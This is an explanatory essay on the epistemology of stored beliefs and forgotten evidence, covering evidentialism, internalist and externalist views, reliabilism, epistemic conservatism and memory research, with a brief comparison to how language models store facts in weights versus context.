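# Stored beliefs, forgotten evidence and information in network weights

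## Evidence a person has and information a person has stored

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Much of it concerns justification, which is whatever makes a belief reasonable. Most accounts of justification appeal to evidence, but at any moment a person is thinking of very little of what she has learned. Some of the rest would come to mind if she asked herself the right question, some is temporarily out of reach, and some has been lost, occasionally leaving behind a belief that was based on it. Epistemologists disagree about which of this information counts as her evidence. A similar question now arises about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because they can store a fact and still fail to produce it when it is needed to answer a question.

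Take a doctor whose patient already uses drug B. She is considering drug A as well. Years ago she read an article reporting that the two are dangerous together. Several things may have happened to that information since:

1. She is thinking of the danger as she decides. Her belief in it is an occurrent belief, one now before the mind.
2. She is not thinking of it but would recall it if she considered whether the drugs interact. This is a stored belief: she has already formed it and keeps it in memory. Many authors call it a dispositional belief.
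3. The fact is still in her memory, but it will not come when she tries. It is an unrecalled fact.
4. She still believes that the drugs are dangerous together and has no idea why. The article is now forgotten evidence.
5. Everything has gone. She remembers neither the article nor the warning, and has no belief about the combination.

The doctor who has forgotten only her reasons shows that memory can fail in part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* distinguishes semantic memory, whose content is a proposition, from episodic memory, whose content is an event in the rememberer's own past. The doctor still remembers the proposition but not the event. The word "stored" also needs a loose reading, because most researchers now think that remembering, at least of events, normally generates new content rather than simply bringing back an unchanged record.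 The doctor can have the warning stored without having stored the article's exact words.

### Evidentialism

Evidentialism is the view that ties justification most closely to evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, state it as a principle about three attitudes, namely belief, disbelief and suspension of judgment. A person is justified in taking one of these attitudes toward a proposition at a given time if and only if the attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a lush lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing there is something green in front of him. The taste of sugar fits disbelieving that sugar is sour. Suspending judgment fits when the proposition is that the number of ducks in the world is even, since nobody's evidence favors even over odd. Feldman and Conee add that if belief comes in degrees, then the more the evidence favors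 a proposition, the stronger the attitude that fits. The doctor's case needs this refinement, because her decision depends on how probable the danger is.

On this view, whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence a person has, not on how responsibly they collected it. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith described a headstrong young physicist who presents a paper and fails even to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith held that the physicist's belief in his own theory is then unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagreed. If the physicist noticed that a respected colleague was objecting, he has some evidence against the theory. If he was too busy admiring his own talk to notice, his evidence and his justification are unchanged, though we can still think badly of his character. Similarly, a hospital may blame a doctor for failing to look up a drug interaction, but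 this doesn't settle whether her belief that the drugs are safe fits the evidence she has. Many people will find this view lenient, and negligent inquiry remains a standard objection to evidentialism.

The harder problem is to explain what it means for a person to "have" evidence. Beddor's *Prospects for Evidentialism* gives the example of a tree with 52 rings. That fact is excellent evidence that the tree is 52 years old, but it isn't evidence Clara has, because she has never examined the tree or heard about it. Evidence possession is the relation between a person and a piece of information that makes it part of that person's evidence. Clara's case is easy because the information never reached her. The doctor did receive the relevant information, and the question is what the doctor must still be able to do with it for it to remain part of the doctor's evidence.

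In a footnote, Feldman and Conee admitted that their principle is difficult to apply here. They found it unclear whether a person's evidence includes propositions he is not thinking of but could recall with some prompting. Their paper, which gave evidentialism its standard form, therefore left open the case of the doctor who would remember if she asked herself the question. Later accounts range from counting only what a person has in mind as evidence to counting everything the person has stored.

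### Support and basing

A person's evidence can support a belief even if they hold it for other reasons. Alfred, another of Kornblith's characters, is justified in believing p and justified in believing that if p then q. He also believes q, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. He distrusts *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer q from those two premises. Feldman and Conee answered that his belief in q is justified, assuming that his overall evidence favors the rule and q, because the belief then fits that evidence. But it lacks a second merit, which they called being well-founded.

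A well-founded attitude has to be justified, and the person has to base it on evidence that she has and that the attitude fits. She must also not have a larger body of evidence that includes the evidence she relied on and that the attitude does not fit. This last condition stops people from picking their evidence. A doctor who vividly remembers the article cannot have a well-founded belief that the combination is safe just by relying on a reassuring leaflet, because the leaflet and the article together do not support that belief.

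More recent authors call the first merit propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. Beddor's example is a Sherlock Holmes who has strong evidence against the butler but concludes that the butler is guilty by reading tea leaves. Holmes believes what he should, but for a terrible reason. Hardly any widely accepted account of what it is to base a belief on evidence escapes counterexamples, according to the essay collection *Well-Founded Belief*. A natural account is causal, so that a belief is based on whatever evidence properly caused it.

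Forgetting affects support and basing differently. On a generous reading of "has", the doctor who cannot retrieve the warning has support for believing that the drugs are dangerous together, but she cannot base that belief on it. The doctor who remembers the danger but not the article firmly believes that the drugs are dangerous together, but it is hard to say what her belief is now based on.

### Internalism and externalism

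Evidentialism does not by itself settle whether justification depends only on what is inside a person's mind, as internalists believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalists as holding that if two thinkers are internal duplicates, the same things are justified for both. Externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can tell that the process is reliable.

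Internalists differ about what "internal" means. Accessibilists mean what a person can reach by reflection, while mentalists mean her mental life as a whole. *Internalism Defended* (Feldman and Conee, 2001) argues for the mentalist reading from pairs of cases. In one pair, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that it is very warm today because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. Bob then steps outside and feels the heat, and his belief is now better justified than Ray's. The weather is the same for both men, so the difference lies in Bob's experience. Such examples show how naturally a difference in justification goes with a difference in what has reached the mind, though Feldman and Conee concede that they do not prove that external facts never matter.

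A person can be both an evidentialist and an externalist. *Evidentialism and its Discontents*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that justification could be a product of evidence under either internalism or externalism. For example, if a person's evidence is everything she knows, two people with indistinguishable mental lives can have different evidence, because one of them is mistaken where the other knows.

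The disagreement is sharpest where a person has been misled through no fault of her own. In a case from Barnett's *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, Tamron has every reason to think that Al is an expert meteorologist, so she believes him when he predicts rain. But Al is a crank. An externalist can say that Tamron's belief is unjustified but that she has a good excuse. Barnett asks what she ought to think instead. She has no grounds for disbelieving the forecast, and suspending judgment despite the word of an apparent expert would be stubborn. If neither alternative is justified for her, and some attitude must be, then belief is justified. An externalist can reply that people sometimes face epistemic dilemmas in which every attitude is wrong, or that a belief can be permissible without being justified. Both replies are coherent, but they give up the attractive idea that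 justification guides a person in deciding what to think, given her situation.

Memory makes it unclear where a person stands, and internalists divide over it. Barnett distinguishes three positions:

- Cartesian internalism restricts the factors that settle justification to present conscious states.
- Synchronic internalism admits all present mental states, conscious or not, provided they are "non-factive and non-historical". Believing something qualifies, since one can believe a falsehood. Knowing does not, and neither does having learned something from a good source.
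- Diachronic internalism also admits past mental states.

The Cartesian and synchronic positions are time-slice theories, according to which justification at a time depends directly only on how things are at that time. The diachronic position is a historical theory, according to which present justification can also depend directly on the past.

All three give the same verdict on Tamron but disagree about the doctor. For a Cartesian internalist, the warning stops mattering when her attention moves from it to the patient's blood pressure. A synchronic internalist can count the stored belief the whole time. The unrecalled fact is harder to classify. It still seems to be part of the doctor's mental life, so a mentalist may be willing to include it, but an accessibilist has an obvious reason to leave it out.

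If the doctor has forgotten her source, a synchronic internalist must evaluate her the same way whether she learned of the danger from a careful medical journal or a worthless pamphlet, as long as her present mental states are the same. A diachronic internalist can distinguish the two cases because he counts past mental states as relevant. He could even say that the journal article bears on what the doctor should believe after she has forgotten both the source and the danger, but the definition of diachronic internalism doesn't require this, since it doesn't specify how much past states matter once the belief is gone.

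Barnett thinks it is misleading to place these positions on a scale from externalism to Cartesian internalism, because all three kinds of internalist agree that justification depends on a person's perspective and disagree about what memory contributes to it. He seems right, since whether the doctor's reading of the article still counts is a different issue from whether Al's incompetence counts against Tamron, who never had any sign of it.

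### Why the doctor's choice depends on the answer

Suppose drug A is worth 10 to the patient if the combination is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. An alternative drug is worth 6 either way. The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. If p is the probability that the combination is dangerous, then drug A has an expected value of

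10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

Suppose 0.02 is the reasonable probability for a doctor who knows only that most pairs of common drugs can be taken together. Drug A is then worth 7.8, more than the alternative's 6. Suppose the reasonable probability rises to 0.90 for a doctor who takes the article into account while allowing that it may be wrong. Drug A is then worth −89, which is 95 less than the alternative. The two options are equal where 10 − 110p = 6, at a probability of about 0.036, so even weak information can change which is better. A vague feeling of having read something bad about drug A might raise the probability only to 0.05, but that is enough to lower the drug's value to 4.5, below the alternative's.

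The doctor who is thinking of the danger should clearly use 0.90. For the doctor who has lost every trace of it, 0.02 is at least the natural answer. The harder cases are the doctor who would recall the warning if she asked herself, and the one who still has it stored but cannot bring it to mind. If only conscious information counts, prescribing drug A was the right choice for both of them on their evidence, even if the patient is harmed, but if everything stored counts, it was a serious mistake. The two views agree on how dangerous the drugs actually are. They differ on which information should determine the probability, and arithmetic can't settle which information to use.

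The step from belief to action also requires an assumption. Feldman and Conee distinguished what a person is justified in believing from what it would be prudent or moral for her to do. Evidentialism therefore yields a recommendation only if we add that the probability in the calculation should be the one her evidence supports. This addition is common and plausible, and it need not excuse carelessness. If the doctor at 0.02 could consult a perfect reference work first, she would prescribe drug A when it is safe and the alternative when it is not, for an expected value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92. Checking is worth up to 2.12 to her, even though she is justified in thinking that the drugs are probably safe. The comparison between drug A and the alternative applies when she has to decide without checking.

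### Weights, context and training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input into output through a very long series of simple calculations. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what those calculations produce. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text the model is processing at any point is its context, which includes the user's question, any documents supplied with it and whatever the model has written so far. Many current models also generate thinking, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and also becomes part of the context.

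Training begins with weights that are largely random. A program feeds the network a passage and checks what probability the network gave to the word that came next. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the word's probability. Suppose an article contains the sentence "Drug A taken with drug B is dangerous", and the network at first gives the last word a probability of 0.10. The error is about 2.3. If later adjustments raise the probability to 0.60, the error falls to about 0.5. Developers repeat this process over enormous quantities of text.

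Training on the article slightly changes the network's weights but doesn't store a separate copy of the text. The same weights also help to produce sentences about football and tax law. A network can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, especially one that appeared many times in training, but ordinarily no one can find the article's warning by inspecting a particular weight. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same between conversations, while each new conversation starts with a new context.

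The warning about the two drugs can therefore affect an answer either because a user pasted the article into the context or because training encoded the fact in the weights. A model does not always recall a fact that its weights encode. It might state the danger correctly when asked what happens if a patient combines drug A with drug B, but still recommend drug A when the question is about a headache and drug B appears halfway down a list of current medicines. Thinking first sometimes helps. If the model goes through the list and writes down what it can recall about each medicine, the warning may appear in that text and so be in the context when the model generates its recommendation.

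## Beliefs that are not being thought about

While the doctor measures a patient's blood pressure, she is not thinking about drug interactions, but most people would say that she still believes drugs A and B are dangerous together. At any given moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs about her past, her work or the geography of the world are stored like this one.

Philosophers disagree about when a belief stops being stored. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who realizes that he needs food for a party, pictures a shop called The Market and goes there. He never consciously thinks that The Market sells food, but the belief plainly guides his action. Some philosophers would call the belief stored because it is unconscious. Frise calls it occurrent because it is active, and reserves "stored" for inactive beliefs. These are the hardest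 to account for. The mental picture of the shop might help to justify the belief that it sells food, since that would explain why the picture came to mind, but an inactive belief has no such picture to support it.

The usual argument for dormant beliefs is simplicity. A woman who puts her phone in her pocket believes it is there, and believes it again an hour later when she reaches for it. It is simpler to suppose that the belief lasted the whole hour than that it vanished and came back.

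### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

Few people have ever multiplied 650 by 362, but anyone who remembers school arithmetic can do it: 650 × 300 is 195,000, 650 × 62 is 40,300, and the total is 235,300. Before doing the calculation, a person has no belief that the product is 235,300. She has only a disposition to believe it, which is a readiness to form the belief. The philosopher Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* distinguishes this from a "dispositional belief", which is a stored belief. The two are easy to confuse because their names are similar and a person with either one can give the right answer when asked. But someone with a stored belief only has to retrieve the answer, while someone with a disposition to believe has to work it out.

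Piazza (2009), in *Evidentialism and the problem of stored beliefs*, reports Audi's explanation of why people form so few of the beliefs they could. Someone who formed a belief for every fact she could see would have a hopelessly cluttered mind. Audi also thought that a belief can go straight into storage. For example, a man who sees that there is a tree in the garden may come to believe it without ever thinking about it.

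The boundary between a belief and a disposition to believe is not sharp. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States, which almost nobody has considered but almost everybody would accept at once. Some researchers call this a tacit belief, meaning that its content follows easily from things the person already believes. One could equally class it with the sum, as a disposition to believe. The difference seems to be how much work the person has to do, and there is no obvious amount at which a belief becomes a mere disposition.

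The distinction matters because being able to reach a proposition is not enough to possess it as evidence. Piazza imagines Tom, who has average mathematical skills and could easily come to believe that 650 × 362 equals 235,300. Tom does not yet possess that proposition as evidence. If a factory has 235,000 bolts and needs to fill 650 boxes with 362 bolts each, it is 300 short, but Tom has no evidence of a shortage until he multiplies.

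### Representations and patterns of dispositions

What counts as a stored belief also depends on what a belief is. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) calls representationalism probably the dominant view among philosophers. On this view, a person believes something by having a representation with that content stored in her mind, where she can use it in reasoning. When the doctor considers prescribing drug A, she retrieves the representation that A and B are dangerous together and reasons from it. The representation is either stored or not, so belief is normally a yes-or-no matter. Mandelbaum takes this idea far enough to hold that if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it even after rejecting it as absurd, because you have stored the representation and it has begun to influence your thinking. He holds that you also still believe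 that dogs are not made of paper.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) defends the rival view, dispositionalism, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as people who believe it typically do. The account relies on dispositional stereotypes, the clusters of dispositions that people associate with particular beliefs. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when she wants one, feel surprised if the fridge is empty, and conclude that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Having the belief is just matching the stereotype well enough in the respects that matter in the context. A mismatch can sometimes be excused. A stingy host who denies having any beer still believes that it is there, because his stinginess explains the denial.

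Much of the case for this view rests on people who have only some of the dispositions that go with a belief. Ellen, for example, studied Spanish for four years and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when she is talking about a man. It is fair to say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make mistakes when speaking Spanish. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing left to find out about what she really believes.

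Forgetting produces similar cases. When he wrote the paper, Schwitzgebel was forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. He could recall it easily at first, later with effort, and by then only with a prompt. He expected that he might one day only be able to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even do that. He might be very sure of the number with one prompt and have no idea with another, so this is different from a steady loss of confidence.

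A representationalist can reply that the number was stored all along and only retrieval was failing. She can also object that dispositionalism describes a pattern without explaining it, whereas a stored representation could cause what the person does. Schwitzgebel answers that dispositionalists can accept that such representations may exist without defining belief by them, just as nobody defines extraversion as having a switch in the brain set to "E".

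The two accounts disagree about the doctor who still has the warning in memory but can't recall it. On the representational account, she believes that the drugs are dangerous together and has failed to retrieve the belief. Schwitzgebel would place her between believing and not believing, because she would recognize the warning if a colleague mentioned it but is about to write a prescription that no one who fully believed it would write. His description is more useful to people who work with her, but it doesn't explain why a colleague's remark would bring the warning back. The remark could do that only if she had retained something of the warning.

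Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that which artificial systems can have beliefs also depends on the theory of belief. In much of the classic literature, thermostats and chess computers could have beliefs only on a strongly dispositional view. Large language models might qualify on more theories, if their capacity to represent things is complex enough.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a stored belief need not even be inside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down what he learns. He looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They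 pointed to four features of his situation:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life. Where its information is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses the information when he retrieves it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

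Clark and Chalmers regarded constancy, availability and automatic endorsement as crucial to belief. They were unsure whether belief also requires past endorsement, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Whether past endorsement is optional makes a large difference to what Otto believes. Suppose a nurse adds a pharmacy's address to his notebook. He has never heard of the pharmacy, but he will trust the address when he reads it. If past endorsement is necessary, he does not yet believe that the pharmacy is there. If it is optional, he already believes this, and it is hard to say why he wouldn't also believe every entry in a trusted encyclopedia he carried and consulted in the same way. Requiring endorsement separates belief from a disposition to believe, much as Audi's distinction does for ordinary memory. It also makes Otto's current beliefs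 depend partly on his history, which some philosophers will dislike. The doctor's article would fail the test for a simpler reason if it were in a filing cabinet she never opens.

### The problem of stored beliefs

What justifies a belief while nobody is thinking about it? Alvin Goldman, a leading reliabilist, turned this question against internalism with an example that Frise names Ichabod. Years ago Ichabod formed a belief in some proposition q on excellent evidence. He has since forgotten the evidence and found no more. He still believes q strongly and affirms it without hesitation whenever he thinks of it, but at noon today he is not thinking of it. None of his other beliefs gives adequate support for q or against it. The argument is short:

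1. At noon, Ichabod's stored belief in q is justified.
2. If internalism is true, the belief is not justified at noon, because nothing in his mental life supports it.
3. Therefore internalism is false.

Goldman thinks most beliefs that seem justified are like Ichabod's in the relevant respects. An internalist who denies that Ichabod is justified therefore risks a fairly sweeping skepticism.

Frise points out that Ichabod's forgetting is a separate difficulty, since people also forget the grounds of beliefs they are thinking about. The problem of stored beliefs remains for a doctor who remembers the article, because she is thinking about neither the article nor the warning while she takes the patient's blood pressure. An internalist who counts stored mental states can answer that her stored memory of the article supports her stored belief about the drugs. This helps, but the same question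 then arises about her belief that she read such an article, which is also stored and also unsupported by her present experience.

Frise (2016), in *Internalism and the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, adds that a theory has to account for both the propositional and the doxastic justification of stored beliefs. Desi has a stored belief that fairies exist. She remembers that her clearly trustworthy brother told her so. By stipulation, this is reason enough to believe it, but she believes it only because she wants it to be true. So she has propositional justification for the belief but not doxastic justification. A satisfactory theory has to imply both of these things even when she is thinking about something else.

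### Dispositions to recollect

Feldman and Conee first replied that stored beliefs are dispositionally justified. The doctor is disposed to retrieve her evidence, and in a derivative sense that evidence is already available to her. Goldman's counterexample is a train passenger who has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. He is not justified in believing anything about the details of the passing landscape, but he is disposed to have experiences that would justify many such beliefs when he opens his eyes. If a disposition to get evidence were enough, he would be justified in holding them with his eyes shut.

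Piazza answers with a distinction, inspired by Audi's, between dispositional evidence and a disposition to have evidence. The doctor has already taken in what the article reported and can recall it. The passenger has never seen the landscape, so he has only a disposition to acquire evidence. This distinction answers Goldman's example well, and it explains why the unworked sum gives Tom no evidence. It helps less with Ichabod's case, because he has lost his evidence and has none to recall.

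In 2011, Feldman and Conee gave an account that does fit Ichabod. They proposed that a disposition to recollect a proposition gives a person defeasible justification for believing it, meaning justification that counts unless something outweighs or undermines it. Recollecting here means having a seeming recollection, in which the proposition comes to mind as something remembered. When Ichabod considers q, it presumably comes to mind this way, as something he knows, and at noon he is already disposed to have that experience. On this view, his original evidence need not survive, and the disposition provides justification whatever caused it, even a brain malfunction.

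The philosopher Thomas Senor objected that what recollection feels like varies with the cue, how much attention the person is paying and what else is on her mind, so there may be no fixed experience for her to be disposed to have. Frise is not persuaded. The warning may come back vividly one day and faintly another, but on both days the same proposition comes to mind as something remembered, and that may be all the justification requires.

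He does think the disposition needs a wider definition. People learn some things on modest evidence and are disposed to recall them only as true, not as known. They may also be disposed to recall something other than the belief itself. For example, Buster is justified in believing that he took the bus today, though he would instead recall the passengers near him, the trees going past and the smoker in the next seat. Gil has a stored belief that he swam in the Gulf of Mexico. He would recall that he swam at a beach in Pensacola and that Pensacola's beaches are on the Gulf, and he would make the connection automatically.

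The greater danger is that the proposal implies that too many beliefs are justified. Matthew McGrath described a man, whom Frise calls Fargo, who has forgotten his childhood telephone number but would recall it if someone named the number and asked whether it was his. McGrath thought it obvious that, before anyone asks, Fargo isn't rational to believe that this was his number. Frise replies that Fargo has forgotten the number in a strong sense and so has no disposition to recollect it. Fargo would recollect it in one special circumstance, but that does not give him the disposition in general.

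This reply works only because the example stipulates that the number is gone, and Frise then gives a case without that stipulation. Margo learned her number and has not forgotten it. She would recognize it if she heard it, but it doesn't come to her when she is asked for it. Feldman and Conee hold that anyone who has learned something and not forgotten it has the disposition to recollect it, which implies that Margo is justified in believing that her number was 555-0142. It is much more plausible that she should suspend judgment until the number comes to her. If a psychologist she trusts assures her that the number is still in her memory, she has good reason to think that she could recall it, but she still should not believe that it was 555-0142.

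The natural fix is to require a strong disposition, so that only what comes back easily counts. Frise objects that nobody has said how easily it must come back. With the right prompt, Margo's number comes back as fast as anything else. He also denies that needing a special prompt makes a disposition weak, since a vase in bubble wrap is as fragile as one without it. The vase is a good example, but the demand for a precise threshold seems excessive. If Schwitzgebel is right that people lose telephone numbers by degrees, the support a disposition gives may also fade by degrees, and it would be surprising if it ran out at an exact point.

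Frise's other objection is harder to answer. Psychologists have found that what a person recalls depends heavily on the question she is asked and on what she has recently been thinking about. So the fact that she learned something and hasn't forgotten it doesn't by itself determine what she is disposed to recollect. In actual cases we are usually more confident that someone has a justified stored belief than that she has a particular disposition, so it is awkward to explain the justification by the disposition.

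### Epistemic conservatism

McGrath's own solution is epistemic conservatism, the view that if a person believes something, she is rational to go on believing it unless she has a reason to stop. A woman who believes that dairy milk comes from cows does not need an argument for the belief or an experience of remembering it. She may keep the belief, whether or not she is thinking about milk, as long as she has no grounds for doubting it, for thinking her memory defective or for suspecting that she formed it badly.

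To test conservatism, Frise states it in terms of two successive moments, t₁ and t₂. On the version about propositional justification, if a person believes p at t₁, she has defeasible justification for believing p at t₂. On the doxastic version, if she believes p at both moments, her belief at t₂ is defeasibly justified.

Desi is a counterexample to the doxastic version. She believed in fairies a moment ago and believes in them now, so on that version her belief is justified, even though only her desire sustains it. McGrath holds that any reason for doubt the person could construct from her own perspective can defeat a belief. But people can seldom tell what sustains their beliefs, and we can suppose that Desi has no way of telling. McGrath acknowledged that cases like hers threaten his theory, and he told Frise in correspondence that they made him prefer the version about propositional justification.

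Frise's duplicate is also a problem for that version. Ric is an ordinary man with a long past and many justified stored beliefs. At noon a demon creates Vic, whose mental states exactly match Ric's. Internalists who count only present mental states must say that the two men are justified in believing the same things. But Vic believed nothing before noon, so conservatism gives him no justification for believing anything at noon. An instant later, it justifies him in believing everything he believed at noon, though his mental states have not changed. An internalist who also counts past mental states can accept this without contradiction, though it is strange that one instant of earlier belief makes so much difference.

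McGrath doesn't think Vic's beliefs at noon could support themselves at noon, and it is hard to see how believing something could be a reason, at that same moment, for believing it. Even if it could, conservatism would have another gap, which doesn't depend on cases involving demons. Ric, like everyone else, has justification for believing things he has never come to believe, and conservatism can't explain this because he has no belief to retain. How far stored information supports such further conclusions is a large, separate question. Conservatism is most convincing as advice not to give up a belief merely because one can't cite its source, but it seems too limited to explain why the belief was reasonable while one wasn't thinking about it.

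### Reliabilism

Ichabod is an easy case for a reliabilist. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman treated memory as a process that takes in earlier beliefs and yields later ones. Such a process is conditionally reliable if true inputs mostly yield true outputs. If 97 of every 100 true beliefs a person commits to memory are still true when she recalls them, her memory is conditionally reliable, even if her false beliefs mostly remain false. On Goldman's account, a belief produced by a conditionally reliable process is justified if the input beliefs were justified. Ichabod had excellent evidence when he formed his belief in q, and his memory has kept it, so he needs no experience at noon to support it.

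Preservationism is the broader idea that memory preserves the justification of the beliefs it preserves. It is a historical theory, and it gives a sensible result for Desi as well. She formed her belief by wishful thinking, which is unreliable, so her memory had no justification to preserve. Her brother's testimony still supports the belief, but a reliabilist needs to say more to explain this support, since her belief did not come from his testimony.

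Vic is again the difficulty, because he has no past and so no earlier justification for memory to preserve. A reliabilist can say that Vic's beliefs are unjustified, however things look to him. Anyone who thought that Tamron, the woman who trusted a crank meteorologist, was unjustified will probably accept that. But those who thought she believed what she should will want to say the same about Vic, and will think reliabilism has solved the problem by leaving out the person's own point of view.

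### The sleeping bird watcher

The replies on behalf of internalism all appeal to something in Ichabod's mind that supports his belief. Andrew Moon argued in *Knowing without Evidence* (2012) that some knowledge has no such support. According to Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, Moon's target was the claim that a person knows something only if she believes it on the basis of evidence she could become aware of at the time by introspection. In a case Perrine modeled on one of Moon's, Sidra is reading ahead in her logic textbook when she considers, for the first time, whether one may infer p from "p and q". It seems overwhelmingly obvious that one may, so she comes to believe it, and then she goes to play volleyball. During the game she still knows that the rule is sound, but nothing about volleyball supports her belief, and as a beginner she has no other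 beliefs about logic that would.

Perrine's other case is Emmett, an expert bird watcher hiking in the mountains. He gets a clear view of a bird and immediately identifies it as a male goldfinch, a species he has seen many times but that isn't known to live in those mountains. He goes back to camp and takes a nap, and while asleep he still knows that he saw a goldfinch. None of his other beliefs supports this, and what he knows about the area's birds counts slightly against it. Perrine calls such a belief basic, because it amounts to knowledge without help from other beliefs, and evidentially isolated, because none of the person's other mental states at the time would be enough to make believing it the fitting attitude. Most evidentialists hold that knowledge requires justification and that justification requires fitting evidence. If Emmett has no evidence while he sleeps, then either he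 doesn't know that he saw a goldfinch or these evidentialists are wrong.

Kevin McCain, an evidentialist, answered Moon in *No Knowledge without Evidence* (2015) by appealing to the disposition to recollect. On this view, Emmett has evidence even while asleep, because he is disposed to bring the goldfinch to mind as something he knows. Perrine responds with a dilemma. Perhaps McCain means that Emmett has a further stored belief that he knows he saw a goldfinch. That might be evidence, but people who form simple perceptual beliefs do not usually form beliefs about those beliefs. Or perhaps McCain means only that Emmett is ready to form such a belief. Emmett is, but readiness to represent something is not itself a representation, and McCain holds that evidence consists of representational mental states or their contents. Perrine compares this readiness to a disposition to yell, which can produce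 a vibration of the air but is not one itself.

Perrine has a strong case against McCain's version of evidentialism, but a weaker one against Feldman and Conee, who are willing to count the disposition itself as evidence and so never accept that evidence must represent something. Perrine's description of Emmett also leaves out that a man who has just had a clear view of an unexpected bird would normally keep some memory of how it looked, as Buster does of the smoker and the trees. If that memory is a separate stored mental state, the belief is not isolated. We can stipulate that Emmett has kept no such memory, but then it is less obvious that he still knows. Sidra's belief is the better example, because a person can easily remember that a rule is sound without remembering the moment she saw that it was.

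### Kim's forgotten topic and his bad reasoning

A Cartesian internalist, who counts only conscious states, can avoid the search. Barnett tests this position with the case of Kim, who recently came to believe q through fallacious reasoning. Kim has no other reason to believe q and has forgotten nothing, but he is now thinking about something else. Jim, who reached the same belief by good reasoning from justified premises, is also thinking about something else. We can suppose their conscious states are now alike.

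A Cartesian internalist must say either that Jim loses his justification whenever his attention wanders or that Kim's belief is justified too. The second option is very hard to accept, because Kim's belief was unjustified while he was reasoning his way to it, and he cannot have improved it by thinking about something else. Internalists who count stored mental states can say that Kim's belief is unjustified, because his bad reasoning is still part of his mental life.

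Kim can nevertheless be defended with the kind of argument that Barnett used for Tamron. If Kim can't justifiably revise his belief, and he must have some justifiable option, then he is justified in keeping it. Brian Weatherson has defended the claim that Kim can't justifiably revise. Kim could revise his belief only by reopening his inquiry into q, and he can't rationally reopen it, because nothing looks wrong to him. The fallacy would be an excellent reason to look again, but he would have to look again to discover it. Weatherson, who isn't a Cartesian internalist, thinks that Kim has no rational option at all, so he doesn't conclude that Kim's belief is justified.

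Barnett accepts that it may be irrational for Kim to reopen the inquiry but denies that revising the belief would therefore be irrational. Weatherson's argument needs the further assumption that an act is irrational if a person can do it only by first doing something else irrational. This looks right for a mathematician who can prove a theorem only by proving a lemma, since her reasons for the lemma are part of her reasons for the theorem. The assumption fails when the irrational step is only a precondition. Sofia, a chess player, spends far more time than she should on an unpromising queen sacrifice and discovers that it forces mate in five. She was wrong to spend so long on it, but it is entirely rational for her to play the sacrifice once she has seen the mate.

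The example shows that Weatherson's assumption is false in general. Whether it settles Kim's case depends on what it takes to be "in a position" to revise. It is rational for Sofia to give up her queen only after she has seen the mate, and Kim has not yet seen his mistake. Weatherson could reply that Kim will be able to revise rationally once he has looked, but that this doesn't show what is rational for him now. Even then, the Cartesian internalist would not have established her conclusion, because she would still have to rule out Weatherson's own view that Kim has no rational option. The judgment that changing the subject can't repair a fallacy is also far more secure than anything in the argument against it.

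### Whether memory stores beliefs at all

Every reply so far has accepted that Ichabod has a stored belief in q. Frise (2018) denies this, assuming representationalism, on which a belief requires a stored representation with the right content. He thinks research on memory then implies that people have few stored beliefs or none, so internalists have nothing to explain.

Psychologists have almost universally rejected the picture of memory as a storehouse from which people take out what they put in. Most information is lost during encoding, when it enters memory. The gist typically remains, and the person interprets it in light of what she has already stored. The content changes again during consolidation, when it settles into long-term memory, and it is consolidated again each time she retrieves and re-stores it. The circumstances of retrieval also add material. After studying a list of related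 words, people often recall the word for the common theme, which was never on the list. Those who have recently heard the name "Hickock" are more likely to give it, wrongly, as Buffalo Bill's last name. Frise thinks memory mainly holds fragments, along with other representations from which people construct the content of a belief when they need it.

His other argument is that even if a representation's content survives unchanged, nothing in storage marks it as believed. When something comes to mind, people use features such as its level of detail to work out whether it came from experience or imagination, a process known as source monitoring. A further process makes them more or less confident in the result, and only then do they endorse it or not. Suppose a man once idly imagined beer in his fridge and stored that scene. In the right circumstances, he would take it for a memory and walk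 to the kitchen. If being ready to act on a stored representation in some circumstances were enough for belief, he would believe there was beer in the fridge even before he made that mistake, and everyone would believe whatever they had once imagined and might someday mistake for fact.

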